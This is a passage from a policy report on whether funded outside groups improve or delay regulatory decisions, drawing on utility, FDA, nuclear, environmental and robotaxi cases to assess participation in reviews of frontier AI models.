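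These organisations can attend the committee on AI standards, comment on drafts and propose wording, but national standards bodies cast the votes. A consumer expert might suggest that a standard for hiring software should require tests with disabled applicants, but would then have to persuade national delegations, many of which include people from industry. The funding pays for a seat and some expertise, and their role is closer to that of an FDA consumer representative than to that of an intervenor with a right of appeal.

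Members draft text in many small groups that meet at the same time, so it matters how many people each interest can send. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and about 9% from civil society. The organisation campaigns on this issue and chose the categories, but the imbalance is to be expected when employers pay their staff to attend. One or two funded experts can't follow every draft. A public authority that wanted public-interest experts to follow them all would have to fund more people or ask the committee to hold fewer meetings at once.

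Even so, the EU funds these bodies every year. As with Oregon's annual grants, this means the representatives are already in place when new work begins.

### Comments written by AI

Writing a competent comment used to take a volunteer several evenings, or cost several thousand dollars if a lawyer did it. An AI model can now produce one in minutes. This could help groups that can't afford specialists, but it also lets anyone send a regulator huge numbers of comments under invented names.

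Agencies received floods of comments before capable AI existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. That is more than half of all the comments Spangher and colleagues collected from 44 agencies over a decade. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A group funded by internet providers spent $4.2 million to generate 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 50 cents each. A college student who supported the rule, working alone, used software to submit 7.7 million.

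Spending one minute on each comment would have taken more than 200 years of full-time work. Agencies and researchers handle such large numbers of comments by grouping those that share most of their text. Tran and colleagues, for example, removed pairs that were more than 90% alike, including two letters about AI and copyright that were nearly identical except for the writer's job. This method doesn't work against AI, which can word every letter differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme and then withdrew them. People who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance, and the language model he used was far weaker than current ones.

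Models can help small groups, but what they tend to write limits the benefit. Spangher and colleagues gave several models 558 proposed federal rules, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with the real comments. For most rules, the models discussed nearly every provision, while human commenters addressed fewer than half of them. A volunteer could therefore use a model to find the clause that matters, which Fan and Yao think individuals lack the skill to do.

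But only 18% to 30% of the points the models made matched anything a real commenter had said. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people, and almost never argued from experience. Most of the models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with unions, and telling them to write from a particular group's viewpoint did not remove the bias. The study used models up to GPT-5, so newer ones may do better. A group can also correct much of this itself. If the rural patients' association told a model how long its hospitals take to install updates and asked it to argue for a delay, the draft would include a fact the regulator could not get elsewhere.

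Developers will use the same AI tools, and can add to what everyone else has to read as easily as their opponents can. Regulators are responding by using AI too, and at least seven federal agencies have reported using it to help analyse comments. This saves staff time, but staff could miss an unusual comment in a summary of a thousand similar ones. Checking that commenters are real people would stop people from using invented names, but it might also deter a developer's employee who wants to report a problem anonymously.

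Formal cases are much harder to flood with fake participants than comment processes, because a regulator admits each intervenor individually and the other side can question the intervenor's witnesses. The cost of intervening also keeps fake participants out, but it excludes small groups too. A regulator that wanted to rely less on comment letters would therefore have a stronger reason to fund the groups it admitted.

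## Whether outside participation changes decisions

Companies send most of the comments on technical rules, but this affects the outcome only if regulators respond to what participants tell them. It is hard to establish whether they do, because nobody sees the same case decided both with and without an outside group. The most reliable research comes close by looking across many regulators and comparing those that face a permanent opponent of the company with those that do not.

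### Utility profits with and without an advocate

A utility's prices include a profit for its shareholders, which the state regulator sets as a percentage of the money they have invested. If shareholders have put in $1 billion and the regulator allows a 10% return, customers pay enough to cover the utility's costs plus $100 million. The law doesn't give a formula for the percentage, so each side can argue for its own estimate.

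*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covers all 1,349 major reviews of electricity prices in the United States from 1980 to 2007. The average return over the period was 13.5%, and regulators allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower in states with an official consumer advocate, after adjustment for interest rates, fuel costs, the size of the regulator's staff and the state's politics. For the average utility in 2007, with $1.75 billion of shareholders' money, the difference came to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of operating income. An advocate's office typically cost $1 million to $2 million a year, so it would have paid for itself even in a state with only one utility of that size.

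The lower return saved each household only about $6 a year. Households gained more, about $42 a year, because regulators in states with advocates put a larger share of the costs on businesses. An advocate may therefore help one part of the public at the expense of another. The $42 figure is uncertain because it relies on only three states that created an advocate's office during the years it covers.

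*Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that political conditions affected a state's chance of creating a consumer advocate's office more than economic conditions such as rising fuel costs did. Politicians who wanted to please consumers might have created an advocate and also appointed commissioners who were hard on utilities. In that case, utilities' returns would have been low even without the advocate.

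Fremeth and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing each state with itself over time, which removes any difference between states that stays constant. Their estimate therefore depends on the 17 states that created an office in 1980 or later, since the other 16 already had one when the data began. Thirteen of the 17 created theirs between 1980 and 1984, shortly before returns started to fall across the country. The study adjusts for interest rates, which fell at the same time, but lists no separate adjustment for each year, so some other national change may account for part of the result.

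Utilities also choose when to ask for an increase. In any given year a utility had about a 28% chance of a review, and an advocate's presence reduced that chance by 14 percentage points. The utilities that still applied presumably expected to do well, so a simple comparison of completed cases, which gives a difference of 0.33 points, understates the advocate's effect. The researchers therefore estimated each utility's chance of a review that year, partly from changes in its fuel costs and in interest rates. Adjusting the returns for that chance gave the figure of 0.45.

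A state's politics might also have changed at about the time it created its advocate. To allow for this, the researchers compared states with and without an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government and takes no part in utility cases. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have an advocate. If ombudsmen have no other connection with utility profits, any difference in returns between the two groups should come from the advocates. This method gives a larger effect, 0.83 points. But the researchers chose ombudsmen because having one suggests a pro-consumer political mood, which could make regulators stricter even without an advocate. The 0.83 estimate is therefore less convincing than the 0.45 estimate, although both effects are in the same direction.

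A 2006 case from Illinois shows how an advocate can influence a regulator's decision. Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11.0%. An expert hired by the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer organisation created by state law, used a different method and argued for much less. The regulator's own staff recommended 10.19%, and the commissioners chose 10.045%. Commissioners must justify their choice from the evidence before them or risk losing in court, so they could not simply ignore the expert. Fremeth and colleagues warn that advocates may achieve less where regulators have a weaker duty to give reasons, as in Britain.

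The study is more direct evidence for having official advocates than for paying outside groups to take part, because it measured whether a state had an advocate's office, not who took part in each review. It also measured prices, and a lower return is not always a better decision, because a utility that earns too little may postpone repairs.

### Comments and the final text of rules

Researchers who study rulemaking usually record what each comment asked for, compare the proposed rule with the final one, and check whether the changes match the requests. Yackee and Yackee (2006) did this for more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules. Their influence grew with their share of the comments, which earlier studies had not found.

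*Comments that Count* (2026) reports similar findings for corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Listed companies' letters were more likely to be cited in the final rules and to lead to material changes, particularly when they favoured managers. The companies that wrote often had weaker governance.

The same imbalance appears after the comment period, when the White House reviews major rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A consumer group that persuades an agency can therefore still lose ground to business groups during White House review.

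Outside groups that lack technical staff can instead organise campaigns that send thousands of near-identical letters. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, compared 1,049 of these campaigns on 22 EPA rules with 417 comments that companies and organisations had written individually. In its responses, EPA mentioned roughly 80% of each kind at least once, but it mentioned the average individual comment 14 times and the average campaign three times.

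Balla and colleagues also checked whether each rule had become stricter or looser on up to five points, such as pollution limits, deadlines and monitoring. A comment that asked for looser limits and a later deadline, and got only the deadline, would score 0.5. Individual comments averaged 0.42 and campaigns 0.26. The researchers do not claim that either kind of comment caused the changes.

The gap is less informative than it seems. Regulated companies and their allies wrote 81% of the individual comments, while environmental groups and others who wanted strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns. EPA may have moved towards industry whether industry sent individual comments or ran campaigns, and the gap was no longer significant in the fullest statistical model. The scoring also worked against campaigns. Most of their letters asked only for a stricter or looser rule, so the researchers compared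 that request with three features of the rule. All but three of the rules had changed in more than one direction, so a general demand for strictness could seldom match every feature.

*Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, examines whether whole coalitions got the rules they wanted instead of comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organisation often produces both. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, may write a long analysis while its digital team collects signatures to support it. The study found little evidence that campaigns made coalitions more successful, but groups may run campaigns mainly when they expect a hard fight, which would hide a benefit. Coalitions did better when they persuaded more members of Congress to contact the agency. Pressure campaigns drew in members of Congress, but those members disproportionately sided with business.

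Agreement between comments and a rule can also be misleading. In 2015 EPA's administrator told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported its proposed rule on protecting waterways, and EPA then issued a rule consistent with them. About 90% of the comments came from campaigns. EPA had wanted the rule before anyone commented, so the campaigns may have changed nothing, or they may equally have helped it resist pressure to back down. Comparing the proposed and final rules cannot reveal that effect, or any influence companies had while the agency was drafting the proposal.

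Agencies do respond to comments that ask for something specific and modest. *When Will They Listen*, a Mercatus Center paper, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about the most economically important federal rules. More than half of requests to clarify the wording succeeded, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies also change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A patients' association, a nurses' union and a software company might therefore have a better chance if they filed jointly than if each filed alone.

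### How often the FDA follows its committees

The FDA's advisory committees offer a clearer record than comments, because the members vote on a set question and the agency then acts. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) reviewed 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, and found that the agency departed from the advice 22% of the time.

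When the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees on approvals, it tended to be more cautious than they were. It was less cautious than they were about the safety of products already on sale. It departed from the advice in 13 of 27 meetings about safety measures, and in 12 of those 13 it did less than the committee wanted, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. An outside body may therefore have the least influence when its advice would require the regulator to act against a product it has already approved. Frontier models would raise the same problem if a danger appeared after release.

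*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and followed most decisions for longer. The agency's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. For new drugs, the result depends considerably on when researchers check the agency's decisions.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
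|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because they leave out votes that a later vote replaced. The agency approved many drugs years after a committee had rejected them, usually without asking the committee again. New evidence may often have appeared by then.

Some of the 88% agreement would be expected by chance. Committees favoured most new drugs and the agency approved most of them, so the two would have agreed on about 62% of new drugs even if their decisions had been unrelated. Daval and colleagues give three explanations for the remaining agreement. Committee members may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Only persuasion would mean that the committees change decisions.

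Neither study separates out the members who represent consumers, so the agreement rates mostly reflect how the agency treats other experts. Zhang and colleagues found that statements by public speakers were not associated with whether the agency departed from the committee's advice. The speakers might still have influenced the committee's own vote, which the study did not measure.

### Savings credited to intervenors

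Supporters of funding often cite much larger benefits from single cases. The California State Auditor describes an intervenor that raised more than 60 issues in a price case and received $784,000. The utilities commission estimated that its work had saved customers $354 million. In another case the commission awarded $586,000 to a group that had hired two consulting firms, and credited it with saving about $130 million. If these estimates are taken at face value, customers saved roughly $450 for each dollar they paid the first group and $220 for each dollar they paid the second.

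In a similar example from Michigan, Westbrook and colleagues credit intervenors in the state's programme with new approaches to setting prices that helped cut a proposed price increase for households by as much as half. They argue from this that steady funding, which lets groups keep their experts from one case to the next, can influence a regulator's decisions.

These figures probably overstate what the groups achieved. The commission that estimated the savings in California could pay a group only after finding that it had made a substantial contribution, so it had a reason to describe the group's work generously. Groups whose arguments failed have no comparable figures, so collections of success stories leave them out.

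Nobody can observe how a case would have ended without the intervenor. Utilities typically receive only a fraction of what they request, and some may ask for more than they expect to get. The regulator's staff and the official advocate also usually oppose the increase. In the Illinois case, the commissioners allowed 0.955 percentage points less than the company had requested. The staff had already recommended 0.81 points of that reduction, so about 15% of it could be attributed to the consumer group. That estimate is uncertain, because the group's evidence may have influenced the staff.

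Official advocates make similar claims. Ohio's office reported that its successes in 2011, the year the legislature cut its budget, included returning $43 million in excessive earnings and $78 million in unjustified charges to one company's customers. An office under political attack has a strong incentive to publish such numbers, and Fremeth and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily check them in a single case.

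The awards could still be good value even though the savings figures are inflated. If the first California group caused only 1% of the savings the commission credited to it, customers still saved $3.5 million from an award of $784,000. Looking at individual cases also leaves out the increases that utilities never request because they expect opposition. The official evaluation of Ontario's funding programme was favourable too, but it did not compare funded hearings with similar unfunded ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

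### Robotaxis in San Francisco

San Francisco's dispute over robotaxis is the best-documented case of outsiders contesting the approval of an AI system. By early 2023, Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, were running driverless cars in the city under restrictions. Cruise, for example, could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city. Both companies asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let them charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

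California leaves the regulation of driverless cars to state agencies, so the city could not veto the requests, and its transport officials protested to the commission. They had collected about 90 reports of robotaxis stopping unexpectedly in traffic during the last seven months of 2022, mostly on streets with public transport. In 2023 the fire department logged more than 50 incidents in which the cars interfered with its work. The city wanted the commission to expand the service in stages and collect more data along the way. Its own evidence came largely from emergency calls and social media, because only the companies had complete records of when their cars stopped.

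On August 10, 2023, after hours of public comment, the commission approved both requests three to one. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted more information about the interference with emergency crews. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but believed the technology could make roads safer. The lack of data therefore weakened the city's case, although it was the companies that could have supplied it.

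A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

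The city's evidence was mainly about blocked streets, so the crash did not prove the city right. Nobody outside Cruise was likely to know how the software would behave with a person under the car. A vote against Cruise in August might not have prevented the crash, since the company could already run driverless cars in the city and offer free rides. Cruise lost its permits because of the crash, a misleading account of it, and a regulator with the power to act quickly.

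Waymo faced many of the same objections but kept growing. San Francisco's legal challenge did not stop the service. In March 2024 the commission's staff let Waymo expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco over the objections of local governments. The following year Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. That result supports the commission's view of the technology's potential, though Waymo has an interest in it.

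The city's warning about blocked streets was more accurate. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic until the company suspended its service.

The city's supporters had more success outside the permit case. In November 2024 the commission adopted broader reporting rules for robotaxi companies. Under a state law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can direct the cars away from an area. The law's author, Phil Ting, represented San Francisco in the state assembly. The protests probably contributed to these changes, as did the Cruise crash and the publicity that followed, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

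### Government consultations on AI

Consultations on general AI policy give outsiders less to contest than permit cases do, and they seem to have had less effect. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73).

The American consultation in early 2024 concerned models whose weights anyone can download. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most participants answered only a few. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its plan for adopting AI, and did not attach the draft plan to the announcement. Six days after the deadline, it published the final plan with the same structure and no indication of what had changed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones.

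Australia did more. Its two-month consultation included roundtables and an online town hall. Five months later the government published a response that tied some of its plans, including a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, to what people had told it. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless concluded that none of the three governments had been truly responsive.

That verdict seems harsh on Australia. It also depends on what governments disclosed, since Aaronson and Moreno did not compare each comment with the final policy, as the rulemaking studies do. A government could use a comment without saying so, or cite one to justify something it had already planned. Many commenters had wanted downloadable models to remain available, and the American agency's July 2024 report advised against restricting them immediately. As with EPA's waterways rule, the match does not show that the comments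 changed anyone's mind.

The low number of responses matters less than Aaronson and Moreno suggest. No consultation on a technical policy attracts a large share of the population, and one good submission about a neglected risk could be more useful than a thousand general ones. The mix of respondents is a bigger concern. Academics sent more than half of Colombia's responses and civil society organisations sent only three, so officials heard little from people who might be harmed by the systems the plan would promote.

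### What nobody has tested for frontier models

No study has tested whether outside participation changes decisions about frontier models, because no government has admitted an outside group as a party to a review of one. Nobody knows whether a funded group would find dangers that government evaluators missed, whether its evidence would lead to stricter conditions, or whether developers would prepare more carefully if they expected an opponent.

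The utility study is a poor guide to how large any effect on frontier AI reviews would be. It covers hundreds of similar decisions about a single percentage, made by regulators who must justify their choice from a public record. A frontier review would involve many kinds of risk, and under the current American framework officials need not give public reasons. With a single federal regulator, researchers would also lack the differences between states that made the utility study possible.

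The regulator could measure the effect of outside participation by funding an outside group in randomly chosen reviews and comparing them with the rest, much as the economists in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. If outside groups raised the share of reviews that ended in an extra safety condition from 5% to 20%, researchers would need about 150 reviews to have a good chance of detecting the change. A regulator that handled 30 models a year would need five years, and the models and the tests would change greatly in that time.

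In a simpler method, the regulator's staff would write down their provisional decision before reading the outside evidence, then publish it later beside the final one. Comparing the two would show what changed after they read the evidence. It would not show any extra care staff took from the start because they expected a well-prepared critic to respond.

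## How much time participation adds

Even if outside groups improve some decisions, critics say that they delay approvals. But a long hearing does not always cause a long delay, because the regulator may schedule it alongside other work. Suppose a regulator's staff need 18 months to review a reactor and an outside group gets a 12-month hearing. The hearing adds no time if it runs alongside the review, but it adds 12 months if it begins only when the staff finish.

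### Sizewell B

The usual British example is the inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station that the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build in Suffolk. According to the National Archives, Sir Frank Layfield opened the inquiry on January 11, 1983, and closed it on March 7, 1985, after 340 days of hearings. He heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection and about 5,000 documents.

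Layfield delivered most of his report in December 1986, and the government approved the station on March 12, 1987. The process took 50 months, with 26 for the hearings, 21 for writing the report and three for the government's decision. Objectors added to the writing time too, because Layfield had to assess their evidence. But the government had asked him to cover far more than reactor safety, including farming, housing, transport and coastal protection, and his report was expected to run to more than 100 chapters.

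A shorter inquiry might not have brought construction forward by the same amount. In late April 1987, weeks after the approval, the nuclear inspectorate was still finalising a safety report with the electricity board (Hansard, 1987). The inspectors may have been waiting for Layfield's recommendations, so it is unclear from the record which process delayed the other.

Sizewell B opened in 1995. In *Meeting of closed minds*, the economist John Kay argues that the inquiry reached the wrong conclusion, because the station would not have made economic sense even if wholesale electricity prices had been twice as high. Kay wrote with hindsight, but the case suggests that a longer inquiry does not necessarily produce a better decision.

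### Contested hearings in American nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published more useful figures in March 2026, when it proposed faster hearings. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes how the existing hearings worked. Once the NRC published a notice, a group usually had 60 days to request a hearing on a new reactor. The group had to show standing (that the decision could affect it directly) and submit at least one contention, a specific challenge supported by facts or an expert. The applicant and the NRC's staff had 25 days to answer, and the group had seven days to reply. A board of three judges then decided whether to admit the group and its contentions.

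Over 20 years, the NRC granted a hearing in 60% of the cases in which someone requested one, although it rejected most individual contentions. A ruling on a contention took about three and a half months on average. Many admitted contentions ended before the judges heard evidence. Four of the eight combined licences that the commission granted for large reactors involved an evidentiary hearing. The commission's model schedule allowed about nine months for that stage, which usually took much longer.

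Much of this time came on top of the technical review, because evidentiary hearings generally did not begin until the staff had finished it. Contested hearings could therefore delay a licence, as critics say, but the commission could have avoided some of the delay by starting hearings earlier, as it now intends to do.

### The new hearing rules

The NRC began changing its procedures in late 2025, after an executive order to license reactors faster. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) that the commission made its first changes without public comment, although one of them affected public access to information.

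In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its mandatory hearings, which it must hold on major reactor applications even if nobody objects. Only the applicant and the staff took part in these hearings, yet they took four to seven months and directly delayed the licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *Idaho National Laboratory Recommendations on Ways to Improve NRC Reactor Licensing*. The hearings now take place at the start of the process and invite the public's views. The commission's notice, quoted in American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), says people can comment early without seeking a contested hearing. Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) objects that the session now comes 30 days after the commission accepts an application, before the safety review exists, and produces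 no findings. The change saves time but gives the public less to respond to.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its final rule on contested hearings on November 3, 2026, and the rule covers cases that the commission announces from December 3. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the commission expects to complete hearings on most reactor applications in about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest cases in under six. Judges will start the evidentiary hearing as soon as practicable after admitting a contention. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the commission's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said the hearing will never be the step that determines how long a review takes.

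If Pociask is right, a contested hearing will normally add no time to a review. However, a group may have to argue its case before it can read the staff's safety findings. It can raise new issues later, but those raised after a set date must meet a stricter test. The commission dropped a proposal that would have kept out some small groups by requiring organisations to hire lawyers. No case has yet gone through the new process.

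### Other causes of delay

*Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power, examines recent reactor licences. Finan wants stricter limits on contested hearings, which can take a year or more, but attributes most of the longest delays to other causes. The table combines these findings with the figures above.

| Cause | What happened | Time involved | Role of outside groups |
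|---|---|---|---|
| Contested hearings | Judges usually waited for the staff to finish before hearing evidence | Nine months planned, often more | They requested the hearings; the NRC set the schedule |
| Mandatory hearings | The NRC reviewed its own staff's work | Four to seven months | None |
| Design changes | Westinghouse amended its AP1000 reactor to meet new rules on aircraft impact | First certified in 2006, certified again in 2011 | Not identified as a cause |
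| Business decisions | Applicants cut investment as the market changed | Several licences took six to nine years | Not identified as a cause |
| Internal reviews | Lawyers, managers and expert advisers worked one after another | Up to a third of the safety review | None |

The licence for two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about three and a half years instead of the expected two to two and a half. Finan attributes the delay largely to the reactor design, whose final certification came only two months before the licence. Before changing the rules on contested hearings, the NRC cut its target for reviewing a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming from 27 months to 19, mainly by running internal reviews in parallel.

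Staff shortages could undo some of these gains. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an unusually high number of staff have left the NRC and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people. No one has published an estimate of how many months the shortages could add.

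A simple comparison of contested and uncontested cases would not separate these causes, because people are more likely to contest large, novel or badly designed projects, and regulators would take longer over those anyway. Similarly, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, intervenors raised more issues at hearings while the commission was also dealing with new safety concerns, and both could have lengthened licensing.

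### Ontario's long environmental hearings

The Ontario legislature heard similar complaints in 1996, the year its intervenor funding law expired. Herman Turkstra, a lawyer who had represented both developers and opponents, told a committee of the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (1996) that an environmental assessment could take five years and cost between $7 million and $20 million. He wanted fewer long hearings, but he blamed the law as much as the participants. He spent half his time on a major case interpreting one unclear section on what an assessment had to contain. When he opposed a project, he listed dozens of objections because the law did not distinguish serious effects from minor ones.

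Turkstra also wanted government agencies to keep to timetables and have enough staff to do so. The Municipal Engineers Association, whose members applied for approvals, described a faster process to the same committee of the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (1996). Since 1987, Ontario had allowed towns to use a standard, pre-approved procedure for roads and water projects, with fixed review times and minimum consultation requirements. The engineers said it had worked well, while landfill projects still faced long and unpredictable hearings.

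These witnesses have a stake in the outcome, and nobody at the hearing compared similar projects with and without outside groups. Their testimony still helps explain how participation becomes slow. A group that can raise any issue at any time has a reason to raise all of them, and an unclear law gives every side more to argue about.

### Studies of environmental review

American environmental reviews offer many more cases, although the public usually takes part through comments and lawsuits instead of hearings. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman et al., 2020) analysed 33,976 Forest Service decisions from 2005 to 2018. The median review took 131 days, and some local offices completed projects in half the time others took. All the offices worked under the same national law, so its requirements alone cannot explain the gap. Differences in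 staffing, types of project and local opposition might explain it.

In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, John Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny (2022) compared how long more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions took at different levels of review. They found that a less rigorous review often did not produce a faster decision, and attributed many delays to small budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the demands of other laws. Their evidence supports hiring more staff before cutting participation, but most Forest Service projects are small, and a nationally contested power line or reactor may be different.

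Lawsuits can take much longer than the review. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permits, studied 387 environmental review cases that federal appeals courts decided from 2013 to 2022. The appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the reviews were published, and the government won about 80% of the cases. The study left out disputes that ended earlier, and a project can sometimes continue during a lawsuit, so 4.2 years is not the average delay. Still, a group that loses in court can delay a developer considerably.

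### Whether early participation saves time later

Supporters of participation reply that hearing objections early prevents lawsuits and expensive mistakes. Turkstra gave this some support, saying that the mere possibility of cross-examination made developers take care that their experts were right from the beginning. He also thought that neighbours would take part earlier if the first decisions on a project were binding.

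The best-known test of the claim that participation prevents lawsuits did not support it. Some American agencies invite affected groups to negotiate a rule before they publish a proposal, partly to avoid litigation. Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) compared such rules with ordinary ones and found that negotiation did not clearly save time. Opponents challenged six of the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of its significant rules overall. The study does not prove that negotiation causes lawsuits, because 12 is a small sample and the agency may have chosen to negotiate its most disputed rules. But it gives regulators little reason to count on participation to prevent them.

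In nuclear licensing, a group admitted to a hearing also gains the right to go to court afterwards. A regulator that admits more groups may therefore face more lawsuits, even if it makes better decisions. The better argument for early participation is that it can expose a mistake while the developer can still fix it cheaply. No one knows how often this happens, because mistakes that a developer avoids leave few records.

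### A 30-day review of an AI model

No outside parties were involved in the only delays so far in American reviews of frontier models, such as the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models. Participation would be hard to fit into these reviews, because Executive Order 14409 provides for no more than 30 days of government access before release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hearing procedure would not fit in that time. Under the NRC's March proposal, a group had 30 days to request a hearing on the fastest track, and the earliest deadline for the judges' decision was 132 days. The NRC estimates that an outside group spends about 1,950 hours on a contested case, which would take 11 people working full time to finish in 30 days.

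The timeline below uses the invented rural patients' association, which wanted 300 hours of work from a security specialist. It assumes that the association splits the work between two specialists, each working 50 hours a week. The other periods are also assumptions, and most are much shorter than a nuclear regulator would allow. In the last column, the regulator has already admitted and funded the association and cleared its experts.

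| Step | New group | Group already admitted and funded |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for admission and money | Days 1–7 | Done in advance |
| Developer answers; regulator rules on both requests | Days 8–14 | Done in advance |
| Hire experts and arrange secure access | Days 15–21 | Done in advance |
| Experts study the model and write evidence | Days 22–42 | Days 1–21 |
| Developer replies in writing | Days 43–45 | Days 22–24 |
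| One-day hearing | Day 46 | Day 25 |
| Regulator decides and gives reasons | Days 47–51 | Days 26–30 |

Admission and funding take 14 days and would fit within the review. The new group runs out of time because its experts need three weeks but do not start until day 22, and the last nine days are reserved for the reply, the hearing and the decision. Shortening the hearing would not help, since it lasts only one day.

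Even the prepared group would have no spare time. It would need the developer's evidence on day 1 and would probably have to present its arguments before government evaluators finished their tests. If the developer changed the model on day 20, the experts might have to repeat their work. A regulator could solve some of this by asking for the evidence earlier, while the developer was still preparing the release. Starting 21 days earlier would give the new group time to participate without delaying the launch, provided the model was ready for testing by then.

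### Four ways to make room

Standing groups with annual funding would save the most time in this example, because the steps that take the first 21 days would happen outside the review. The cost would be manageable. The association's budget covered 850 hours of expert and legal work, so a team examining 20 models a year at that rate would need nine or ten full-time staff. The main drawback is that a new model might create a danger that none of these groups know about. Reserving money for newcomers would only partly solve this, because they would still face the 51-day timeline.

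Groups could also take part when the regulator sets the thresholds that trigger a review or a refusal. Nuclear law already settles some questions in advance. Once the NRC has certified a reactor design, opponents cannot reopen the certified issues in a later case without a waiver. Under the NRC's proposal, certification would shorten the schedule for a first round of contested issues on a new reactor only from 237 days to 212. Settling issues early can also move the delay to an earlier stage, as it did at Vogtle, and Ontario's municipal engineers feared the same from early decisions on scope. For AI, a threshold rule would help most where one test applies to many models. Outsiders would need a similar waiver if a model showed a dangerous ability that the rule had not anticipated.

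Provisional approval would let the developer release a model while the hearing continued. The NRC already does this with reactor changes that pose no significant hazard. But a group that wants to stop a nuclear licence during the hearing must show that serious harm is imminent and certain, or that the group is virtually certain to win. Hardly any group could prove that about a new AI model, so an AI regulator would need an easier test. The regulator could also limit the provisional release to a small number of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If the government allowed a limited release on day 30, the new group's hearing would end 21 days later, before the model reached everyone. A limited release would not work for a model whose weights the developer had published.

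Holding hearings only for the highest-risk releases would cause the least delay overall. If each hearing added 21 days, hearings on 20 models a year would add 420 days of delay across the industry, while hearings on two of them would add 42. The NRC's three tracks work on a similar principle, but its staff can usually tell a new reactor from a small increase in power by reading the application. An AI regulator may discover a model's most dangerous abilities only during testing, when half the 30 days have passed. It would need the power to stop the clock when a test result moved a model into the high-risk group. Outside groups should also be able to request a hearing on a model the regulator had classed as routine, and get a ruling within a few days.

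## Taking part when the evidence is confidential

Even with enough time and money, an outside group cannot test a safety case (the developer's argument that its system is safe enough to release) without reading it. Developers and regulators often have good reasons to withhold part of it. Regulators in other fields have spent decades working out who may read confidential evidence and on what conditions, and some of their methods could work for AI.

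### Trade secrets, security-sensitive details and classified material

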